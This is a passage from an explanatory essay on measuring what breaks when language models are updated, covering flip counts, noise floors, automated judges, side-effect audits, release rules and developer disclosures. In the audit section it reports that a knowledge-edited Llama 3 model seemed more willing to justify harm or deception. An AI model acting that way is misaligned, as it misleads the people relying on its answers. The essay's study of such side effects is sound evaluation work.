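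Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs of each scenario. But the paper's formula for comparing two versions gives 215 runs of each version for a 90% chance of detecting a drop from 90% to 80%. For a suite of 50 scenarios, that is 10,750 runs per version.

To reduce the number of runs, Bhardwaj uses a sequential test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In experiments with four models, it stopped after an average of 22 runs instead of 100. The agents passed every run, which lets the test stop early. Agents that sometimes fail will need more runs, and Bhardwaj calculates an average of about 52 for an agent that passes exactly 90% of the time.

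Bhardwaj also turns each run into a behavioral fingerprint, a short list of numbers describing features such as tool use and the number of steps. In the paper's main table, fingerprints have 86% power to detect a change (the text also gives 79%), compared with zero for pass rates. No pass rate fell in these experiments, so there was no regression for them to detect. Like churn, fingerprints measure how much behavior changed, and Bhardwaj leaves tests with deliberately introduced regressions to future work. The advertised 100% cost saving comes from analyzing stored runs, but as the paper acknowledges, stored runs of the old version can't show whether a new version has regressed.

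### An audit that writes its own hypotheses

Even a carefully built suite will miss a side effect that nobody expected. The cross-effect matrix for steering has the same limitation, because its researchers chose the 67 behaviors beforehand. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, let a language model propose the differences instead. Their audit has five main steps:

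1. They sort a large set of prompts into groups with similar meanings.
2. Both models answer the same prompts with the same settings.
3. For each group, GPT-5 reads about 20 answers from each model and describes how they differ in no more than 100 words.
4. Another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, reads the description and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 hasn't seen. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
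5. A statistical test checks whether these scores separate the two models better than guessing would, with false-discovery control across all the descriptions.

A description that passes helps tell the models apart on new prompts. GPT-5 then summarizes the passing descriptions into themes, which are not themselves tested. The whole process costs about nine cents per description, excluding generation of the two models' answers.

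To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as wanting power or believing in Hinduism. They did this for 36 traits, four times each, and ran the audit on prompts about the other 35. When the model answered as a Hindu, for example, it cited the Vedas in reply to a statement about same-sex attraction, and the audit's description mentioned a Hindu viewpoint.

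In all 144 runs, at least one of up to 35 descriptions matched the hidden trait. This standard is lenient because one match was enough and a language model decided what counted as a match. If it wrongly reported a match just 5% of the time, 83% of runs with 35 descriptions would contain at least one false match. On average, 65% of prompt groups revealed the trait, which is a more informative measure. The share ranged from 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model seemed reluctant to express, to 88% for wanting to influence the world. These instructions could affect every answer, so a subtle side effect would be harder to find.

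Pope and colleagues then audited three real interventions. The table shows how many descriptions passed the test, averaged over three runs:

| Intervention | Statements about personality and values (135 groups) | Openings of Wikipedia sentences (50 groups) | Questions about misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation of Llama 3.1 8B | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B | 41 | 37 | 13 |
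| Unlearning of Harry Potter in Llama 2 7B | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The rows aren't fully comparable. Qwen scored 120 answers per description for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning, and having more scores makes smaller differences detectable.

Distillation trained the model on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. As expected, the model then reasoned step by step and stayed on the subject. It also became more likely to describe itself as an AI without goals of its own and to favor human supervision, changes the training wasn't meant to produce.

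The edits were supposed to change ten isolated facts, including one that placed a man's death in Tirana, the capital of Albania. But the edited model brought up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts, and it described entertainers as political figures. It also treated ordinary statements as items on a psychological questionnaire and seemed more willing to justify harm or deception. The usual test for such traits compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of an answer. Those probabilities moved by only about 0.015 on average, so the test would have missed nearly all of these changes.

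The unlearning was meant to make the model forget Harry Potter. The audit found no change in personality or values, but when the model completed sentences about people and things, it more often left blanks or gave vague or false answers. The effect was small. When Qwen scored one answer from each model, it ranked the two correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A description can pass the test without being true in every detail. Suppose one reads "mentions Albania more often and is more willing to deceive." Qwen might identify the edited model from the mentions of Albania alone, and the description would then pass even if the claim about deception were false. Pope and colleagues warn that the descriptions tend to combine several differences. A team that finds a worrying description should write a separate set of cases for each claim in it, with its own pass rule, and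 run both models on each set.

The results also depend on which model does the blind scoring. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite replaced Qwen, the average number of confirmed descriptions per set of prompts fell from 29 to 14 for editing and from 3.3 to 0.3 for unlearning. With GPT-5 nano, the figures were 17 and 0.7. All three scoring models ranked the interventions in the same order, but much of the evidence about unlearning depends on Qwen's scores.

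### Many behaviors or many cases for each

A broad suite has few cases for each behavior. Suppose 10% of the answers flip. With 1,000 cases, the 95% interval for a change in the pass rate is about two points either way. Dividing those cases among ten behaviors widens each behavior's interval to about six points either way. With 50 behaviors and 20 cases each, each interval is about 14 points either way, so only severe damage would be clear.

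An audit has the same trade-off. For 135 descriptions, Pope and colleagues calculated the lowest AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) that would be significant under a strict correction for multiple tests:

| Answers scored per description | Lowest significant AUROC |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.72 |
| 120 | 0.68 |
| 200 | 0.64 |
| 400 | 0.60 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many scored answers. Their actual correction is less strict when many descriptions are true, so these limits are conservative.

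Their audit includes a default instruction for GPT-5 to avoid themes it has already covered. In a side test on the edited model, this instruction lowered the number of confirmed descriptions from 18 to 9, because GPT-5 had to skip the most obvious differences. The remaining descriptions overlapped slightly less.

There is no accepted rule for how much a suite should cover. Huo and colleagues report that developers rely on their own judgment, for example by sampling real requests or choosing unusual cases by hand. Bhardwaj suggests several measures, the simplest of which is the share of an agent's tools that the suite uses. This measure reveals obvious gaps, but a suite could use every tool once and still miss most regressions.

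A reasonable compromise is to write many cases for the few behaviors where a failure would do the most harm and a few cases for each of the others, then add new cases for any small group that looks worse.

### Suites that go out of date or become targets

The correct answer to a frozen test case can change, such as when a shop revises its refund policy. As with a knowledge edit, the team then has to grade both models' answers with the new answer key. The team should also number each version of the suite so that it doesn't compare scores based on different keys.

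Recorded agent runs go out of date too. Chawla and Koul make a test stop with an error if the new code calls a replayed step more or fewer times than in the recording. This catches an extra loop or a missing retry, but not steps that happen in a different order.

A suite also becomes less informative when a team uses it to choose between versions. Suppose a team writes 20 equally good prompts, each with an 80% chance of passing any given case in a 500-case suite. The best scorer will typically land about 3.3 percentage points above 80% by luck alone. That advantage will disappear on new cases, as it did for two of the three modified coding agents in Nguyen's experiments. Repeatedly rewriting a prompt to fix failures in the suite can also fit it to those particular cases instead of the behavior they represent.

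The team can guard against both problems by setting aside part of the suite and running it only to decide on a release. If developers use those results to make repairs, the reserved cases become ordinary test cases and the team needs to reserve new ones. Adding cases from recent use also helps keep the suite relevant.

### False flips from automated judges

Many pass rules require a judgment, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source. Teams often use a language model to make these judgments, and its mistakes can create flips.

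Suppose a judge grades the answers in the 1,000-question example and makes a random mistake on 5% of them. An answer that was right both times will look like a break if the judge grades it correctly the first time and wrongly the second, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. The same is true of an answer that was wrong both times, if the judge makes its mistake the first time. Together, the 900 answers whose grade didn't really change produce about 43 false breaks and 43 false fixes:

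| | True count | Count from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks | 40 | 79 |
| Fixes | 60 | 97 |
| Net gain | 20 | 18 |

The net gain is almost right, but the number of breaks has nearly doubled. A judge accurate enough to compare average scores may therefore be too inaccurate to count flips.

Measuring the noise floor with the same judge partly corrects for this. If the original model repeated its answers exactly, the judge would still produce about 95 flips between the two runs. Subtracting these from the 176 observed flips leaves 81, which is closer to the true 100 but too low, because grading errors also hide some real flips. If an answer's text is identical in both runs, the team can avoid a false flip by reusing the first grade.

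Bhardwaj recommends using fixed rules where possible and otherwise averaging several judgments. Averaging reduces random mistakes, but not those the judge makes every time. Arawjo's remedy of having people grade a sample can reveal such mistakes, though people also disagree with each other. Two members of Pope's team and the language-model judge each decided whether 60 descriptions matched a hidden trait. The two people agreed with each other on 77% of the descriptions, and the judge agreed with one of them on 83% and the other on 77%.

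A judge's consistent mistake distorts the comparison most when the intervention triggers it. If a judge favors long answers and fine-tuning makes a model write longer ones, many wrong answers will appear to have been fixed. Two runs of the original model won't reveal this, because both contain the shorter answers. The people checking the grades therefore need a sample of answers from the original and fine-tuned models, including some whose grade stayed the same, without knowing which model wrote each one.

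## What a report of an intervention should contain

A report should give the four counts in the before-and-after table, because readers can use them to calculate both accuracies and any rate based on grades. Readers also need to know how the team obtained the counts and how much they would vary in another run.

| Entry | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Right both times, breaks, fixes, wrong both times | The two accuracies alone can't show how many answers changed |
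| Wrong answers that changed to other wrong answers | People and software may have adapted to the old mistakes |
| The divisor of every percentage | The same 40 breaks can be 4.0%, 5.7% or 14.3% |
| Intervals | Another set of questions would give different counts |
| The noise floor | Some answers would have changed without the intervention |
| Model versions, prompts, decoding settings and software | A difference in any of these can flip answers |
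| Number of runs and training seeds | One run or one trained model may be unusual |
| How the team chose, weighted and excluded questions | These choices can change the rates |
| The answer and grade for every question | Others can regrade the answers and see which ones broke |

A report may need to give more than a model's name to identify the model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that the name deepseek-chat covered ten documented releases over nineteen months. Software can also vary unnoticed. In the experiments for *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, one program selected one of three kernels depending on which other packages were installed, and didn't record which. The researchers had to add their own check to find out which kernel had run.

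The same study shows why the weighting of questions matters. Its full set contains more questions from some tests than from others, but its main comparison gives twelve tests equal weight. Equal weighting alone raised the compressed models' flip rates by 26% to 36%.

A report should also state whether anyone used the test questions to design the intervention. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, accuracy was 95.3% when the model rewriting the prompt had access to the test questions and 73.4% when it didn't.

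Once a provider retires the old model, a team can't make a paired comparison unless it has saved that model's answers. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku through its own service in April 2026, and Amazon listed it only until September. A team that has to keep its questions private can still publish the grades under anonymous question numbers.

### The running example, reported in full

Suppose the original model in the 1,000-question example is noisier than the previous sections assumed. When the team reruns it, 25 right answers become wrong and 25 wrong answers become right. The excess over the rerun is 40 − 25 = 15 breaks and 60 − 25 = 35 fixes. The intervals for the excess also depend on how many questions changed in both comparisons. Here, those questions were 10 of the breaks, 10 of the fixes and 5 of the changed wrong answers.

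| | Original and changed model | Original model run twice | Excess (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 660 | 675 | – |
| Breaks | 40 | 25 | 15 (2 to 28) |
| Fixes | 60 | 25 | 35 (19 to 51) |
| Wrong both times | 240 | 275 | – |
| Of these, changed to a different wrong answer | 25 | 10 | 15 (5 to 25) |

The rest of the report gives the rates and the conditions of the test:

| Entry | Result (95% interval) |
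|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70.0% before, 72.0% after |
| Change in accuracy | +2.0 points (0.0 to 4.0), exact p = 0.057 |
| Breaks / all 1,000 answers | 4.0% (3.0% to 5.4%) |
| Breaks / 700 previously right answers | 5.7% (4.2% to 7.7%) |
| Fixes / 300 previously wrong answers | 20.0% (15.9% to 24.9%) |
| Changed answers / all 1,000 answers | 12.5% (10.6% to 14.7%) |
| Flip rate / all 1,000 answers | 10.0%, of which 5.0 points exceed the noise floor (3.0 to 7.0) |
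| Runs | Original model twice, changed model once |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7, limit of 2,000 tokens, same prompt, software and server |
| Questions | A fixed set of independent questions, none excluded, none used to design the intervention |
| Published files | All 3,000 answers and grades, with the prompts and model versions |

Because the changed model ran only once, its own noise is unknown, and the excess can't show which questions the intervention damaged.

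Here is a three-sentence summary of these results beside a misleading one:

| Complete summary | Misleading summary |
|---|---|
| The intervention broke 40 of the 700 answers that had been right (5.7%) and fixed 60 of the 300 that had been wrong (20.0%). Accuracy rose from 70% to 72%, but the true gain could be anywhere from about zero to 4 points. A second run of the unchanged model broke 25 answers and fixed 25, which leaves an excess of 15 breaks and 35 fixes. | The intervention significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.046). It corrected 20% of the model's mistakes and broke only 4% of its answers. |

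Every number in the misleading summary is correct, but the 20% is a share of 300 answers and the 4% is a share of 1,000, which makes fixes look five times as common as breaks. As shares of all 1,000 answers, fixes are 6% and breaks are 4%. The p-value comes from a more lenient version of McNemar's test, and the summary omits the noise floor, so readers can't tell that an unchanged model would have produced more than half as many breaks. A critic of the intervention could mislead just as easily by reporting only that one in seven of the new model's mistakes is one the old model didn't make.

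### Weighing breaks against fixes

A team can combine the two counts into one score:

net benefit = fix weight × fixes − break weight × breaks

If both weights are 1, the result in the example is 60 − 40 = 20. This is the change in accuracy multiplied by the number of questions, so equal weights give no more information than the change in average accuracy.

Unequal weights need a stated reason, such as the cost of repairing an error. They also have to apply in both directions. Suppose 4 of the 40 breaks and 3 of the 60 fixes concern drug doses, and the team decides that a wrong dose is w times as bad as an ordinary mistake. The net benefit is

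(57 + 3w) − (36 + 4w) = 21 − w

so the intervention is worthwhile unless a dosing error is more than 21 times as bad as an ordinary one. If the team had given the extra weight only to the breaks, the intervention would have seemed harmful at any weight above 6. Reporting the weight at which the decision changes lets readers who disagree with the team's choice draw their own conclusion.

Loss of trust is a weaker reason for severity weights than direct harm. Freel and colleagues (2025) note that some studies found a similar loss of trust after any noticeable error, however severe. Others found that the loss depends on how easily people can detect the error and how they interpret it.

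Some breaks need a separate limit instead of a weight. With weights, enough corrected trivia answers can offset any number of lost safety refusals, and a limit prevents that. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) credits Xie and colleagues with formulating model updates with such a limit, where the negative flip rate must be zero or at most a chosen value. It applies the same idea to a model that answers questions about images. The model learns to decline unanswerable questions as often as possible, with a limit on how many of its previously correct answers it may lose.

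### What a break costs people who trusted the old model

People who know a model well can lose more from a break than they gain from a fix. Suppose a user has learned exactly which of the old model's answers to accept in the 1,000-question example. As in the 2019 game by Bansal and colleagues, the user earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and gets nothing for working out the answer alone.

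| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 700 | 0 | $28.00 |
| Just after it, with the old habits | 660 | 40 | $20.00 |
| After learning the new model's weak spots | 720 | 0 | $28.80 |

At first the 40 breaks cost $8.00, while the 60 fixes earn nothing because the user still doesn't accept those answers. Once the user has adapted, the intervention is worth 80 cents per 1,000 questions. If adapting took 1,000 questions, recovering the loss would take another 10,000. Real users never know a model this precisely, so the example is exaggerated, but it gives a reason to weigh breaks more heavily than fixes while users adapt, and equally afterward.

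Newer research suggests people may not notice that they need to adjust. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs with the help of a face-recognition model. Each person did eight searches, each with an older or newer model chosen at random, and judged whether the model had changed since the previous search. They were right 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They reported a change in 57% of cases where there was one and 62% of cases where there wasn't.

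People found 62.6% of the correct matches with the newer model and 56.1% with the older one, but the matches they chose were no more likely to be correct. Because the models alternated at random, participants had little chance to learn when to trust either one. The study therefore shows that people can fail to notice an update, but it doesn't measure the harm done when an update breaks answers they had come to rely on.

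*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence from Pareek and colleagues that simply telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes a doctor who sees two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before a diagnostic program is updated and one after, and gets a different diagnosis for each. The newer diagnosis isn't necessarily better, and the doctor can't tell which to believe from an improvement in average accuracy. Hatherley suggests that developers issue "update cards" describing changes in performance, limitations and biases. But frequent updates would make the cards hard to maintain, and general information may not help with a particular patient.

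### The case against penalizing breaks

A strict limit on breaks can favor a worse model. Suppose a team allows at most 20 breaks per 1,000 questions. It would reject an update that breaks 30 answers and fixes 150, but accept one that breaks 10 and fixes 15.

Training a model to avoid breaks can also hold back its improvement. Bansal and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 200 examples and then on 5,000, to predict outcomes such as hospital deaths and unpaid loans. The updated classifiers were better at ranking cases by risk, but they broke between 24% and 60% of the previously correct predictions. The researchers then changed the training objective to

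total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on examples the old model got right

where λ sets the extra penalty for breaks. A moderate penalty prevented some breaks at little cost in performance, but preventing nearly all of them could make the new classifier noticeably worse.

Hatherley adds that updates are often necessary because the world has changed, for instance when a hospital starts to serve a different population. Staying close to the old model would then preserve outdated behavior. In some fields, nobody can say for certain which changes are breaks, because the correct answer is itself unsettled. Doctors, for example, have no universally agreed definition of sepsis.

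Compatibility and improvement sometimes conflict only mildly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that learn new categories. Protecting the margins of the old categories reduces breaks but can make the model worse at the new ones. The study's full method reduced breaks on two image benchmarks while keeping or improving overall accuracy. A team that penalizes breaks should therefore report how many fixes it lost to the penalty, as the comparison of ATLAS with other fine-tuning methods did.

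### Setting the release rule in advance

A release rule states which results will lead a team to adopt an intervention. The team has to write the rule before testing the changed model, or they may choose limits that the results already meet.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a separate requirement for each kind of risk. For a programming assistant, they suggest requiring more than 95% of the database code to pass its tests, all structured output to have the right format, and no security violations. They acknowledge choosing the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. That trial used only 25 prompts, and even if a model passed 25 independent security tests, its true violation rate could be as high as 11%.

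Suppose the team in the running example had set these requirements:

| Requirement | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The one-sided 95% upper bound on breaks is below 8% of previously right answers | 7.3% | Pass |
| The model refuses all 300 harmful requests in a separate safety test | 300 refusals | Pass |
| The whole 95% interval for the accuracy gain is above 1 point | 0.0 to 4.0 points | Inconclusive |

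A limit of 3% on breaks would have rejected even the unchanged model, whose second run broke 25 of the 700 right answers (3.6%). The safety requirement has a similar problem, because a model that wrongly answers one harmful request in 1,000 has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 requests. The rule should therefore state how many times the team will repeat a failed request and which result will block the release.

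The report should also state what the team will do if a result is inconclusive, such as keeping the old model or running a larger test with new questions. If the true gain is 2 points, the test would need about 7,800 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain exceeds 1 point.

The accurate wording for the third result is "This test could not establish whether accuracy rose by more than 1 point." The result doesn't justify saying either "accuracy did not improve" or "accuracy improved by 2 points." Kotawala also suggests reporting the number of questions in the test divided by the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size. In the example this ratio is about 0.51, meaning the test had about half the questions it needed, so the inconclusive result doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

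*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives an example of careful wording. The researchers predicted that updating a model that grades essays would leave a standard measure of agreement unchanged, within a limit they set beforehand. None of the five updates met that limit. For four, the 90% interval for the change excluded zero, so the researchers reported that agreement had changed. For the fifth, an update of Llama, the interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030, and they called the result inconclusive.

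### What developers disclose

Developers publish a lot about new models, but mostly overall results. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that offer their own models to software developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Seven published numerical safety results and six compared safety between versions. Only Anthropic named the exact version it had tested, and some of its results were the highest scores from several internal versions. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model they were using was the one in the safety report.

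The version comparisons that Abraham and Bucknall describe use overall rates and scores. Google's 2026 model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gives changes in refusal rates since Gemini 3 Pro. An overall refusal rate can rise even if the new model answers some harmful requests that the old one refused.

Anthropic's 2026 announcements also describe progress by area. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the model as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, with gains in areas such as programming and computer use. Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists gains over Sonnet 4.6 but also discloses a step backward, rating the new model's alignment risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports substantially better results than Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity tests. Readers can't tell from these statements how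 many tasks the older models completed and the newer ones fail.

Chishti and colleagues conclude that providers rarely disclose regressions, so customers have to find them themselves. Regressions can be common. Mitra and Mahmud cite a 2024 study in which Ma and colleagues tracked how updates to hosted models affected the detection of toxic text. Overall, 10.9% of individual predictions got worse. When an update raised average accuracy, it still broke some previously correct predictions in 87.9% of cases.

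Customers may not be free to publish such tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies had terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly restrict it. A company that runs the same tests on two versions has the answers it needs to count breaks. It could publish the four counts for each test without revealing any of the questions.
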